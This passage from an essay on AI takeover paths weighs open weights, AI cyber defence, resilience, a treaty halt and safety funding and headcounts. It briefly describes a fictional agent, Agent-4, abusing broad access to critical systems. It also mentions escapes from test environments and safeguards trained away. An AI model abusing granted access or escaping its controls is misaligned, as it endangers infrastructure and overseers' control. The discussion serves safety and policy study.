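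Narayanan and Kapoor see another problem with concentration, since one flaw can affect thousands of products that rely on the same model, much as computer worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They also worry that when only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers can study them closely.

Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine the model, and lets firms and governments run it without depending on a foreign supplier. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* says that open models prevent a concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Once the weights are public, no one can recall them, and users can cheaply train away the model's safeguards.

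Two approaches could partly resolve this conflict. Companies can let outside evaluators study a model without publishing its weights, as Amodei has proposed. This preserves much of the scrutiny but does not spread power. Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive later training. The Centre for Future Generations considers these methods to be at an early stage, and expects that if they fail, Europe will have to choose between dangerous models and restrictions that leave it more dependent on others.

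Using AI for defence creates a less obvious conflict. Attacks by AI may be too fast for human security teams, so the think tank wants AI to help protect power, water and other critical systems. The defending AI needs broad access to those systems to do this well, but a misaligned AI would want the same access. In Veld's story, Agent-4 abuses such a role. Constant adversarial testing and limited permissions would help, though each limit might slow the defending AI's response to a real attack.

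### Four views on priorities

Some people would concentrate on one path. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If AI arrives that soon, there will be little time to correct mistakes and few people ready to help, whereas later funders can adjust if it takes decades. A plan that matters only if AI arrives soon may therefore deserve more money now than the probability of that scenario alone would suggest.

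The most likely path isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose path A has a 70% chance, but the best programme could cut its risk by only 2%. Path B has a 30% chance, and a programme could cut its risk by 20%. Work on A would reduce the total risk by 1.4%, and work on B by 6%. Stix and colleagues follow similar reasoning when they concentrate on an AI's access and permissions, which people can change today. But specialists may overrate the path they know how to work on.

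Others would spread their effort across paths. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams do this, organising their work by theme and hedging across different arrival dates. Spreading works well when the first grants in a field achieve the most and when nobody can predict the path, but badly when each path gets too little money to achieve anything. A large funder can hedge more easily than a small one, which may do better to look for gaps the large funder has left.

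Narayanan and Kapoor would build general resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and they doubt that anyone can identify its risks in advance. They describe three groups of "no regret" policies that should help whatever happens:

- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets
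- building the capacity to respond, for instance through technical expertise in government and transparency from developers
- direct defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

A fourth group includes open models and competition between regulators. The two researchers acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and changing course if the evidence changes.

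Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools too, often with better access to the software, and software became safer. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this transition was painful and that AI may again favour attackers for a time. They still prefer building resilience over restricting who may have powerful AI, because open models follow the best closed ones within months.

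The weakness of this approach for takeover is that society usually becomes resilient by surviving failures and learning from them. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, compares AI to fire and electricity, which people made safe with hydrants, building codes, insulated wires and circuit breakers. Zaremba admits that this took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, while AI is changing within years. People can rebuild a burned city with better materials, but they could not apply the lessons of a takeover if they had permanently lost control. Resilience is therefore most convincing on paths where many smaller failures come first.

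Governments have also been slow to pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the number of agencies, companies and local bodies that would have to cooperate. An order that restricts a few AI companies is simpler, and the companies bear most of the cost.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should stop building such systems, because every path to superintelligence ends with everyone dead. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. If he is right, the differences between programmes X, Y and Z hardly matter, since none would work once a superintelligence existed. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book, says that a treaty would need strict monitoring and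 enforcement, and cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents.

A Lawfare review argues that the book's conclusion depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last two are largely questions about the path, so the case for a halt depends on the path more than it first appears. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was only 20% could still find that case persuasive if they also believed that a treaty would work and that its downsides were tolerable.

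Whether a treaty would work is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to make. This claim seems too strong for the largest AI projects. The Centre for Future Generations describes several European technologies, including the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, as irreplaceable in global chip production. Governments could use such dependencies to limit the supply of new chips, but controlling the millions that already exist would be much harder, especially as training becomes cheaper. Even if everyone obeyed a treaty banning more powerful models, firms could keep replacing people with existing ones, and some people might gradually lose influence.

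### How funders and companies divide their effort

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its spending on biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already exceeded $150 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

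Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the main donors, lists expected funding totals for 2026 that add up to about $1.85 billion. Some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are estimates. Still, more than half comes from Coefficient Giving, so its view of the likely path greatly influences the whole field.

Other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, certificates for data centres and off-switches. The fund is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting rival AI companies to start inspecting each other, with a focus on leaks and escapes from test environments. These inspections would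 help most if the danger began inside an AI company.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, has chosen to focus on resilience. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see AI itself as only one of the things it depends on. In June 2026, the foundation was arranging more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of these grants by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the money.

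Evidence about AI companies' own effort is much weaker. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to sort the titles of three companies' publications up to 2025. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But companies keep secret most of their work on making models more capable, and readers pointed out that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how the companies divide their staff or compute.

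Staffing gives another rough indication. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% of job openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. But job openings show where companies want to grow, and a company could expand its sales and safety teams at the same time.

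None of these sources divides spending by takeover path. The closest substitute is the headcount in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated that about 600 people worked on technical safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Its list of technical organisations shows about 120 people working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and 100 on testing. It lists two people under "lock-in risk", the danger that a bad arrangement of power becomes permanent.

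The list undercounts the people who study gradual disempowerment. It leaves out many academics and puts some researchers, including Kulveit's group, under other headings. A small number of researchers also doesn't prove that more money would help, since few people have yet proposed reforms that would clearly work. But even ten times the listed number would be only 20 people, and most of the broadly useful safety work does little to address this path.
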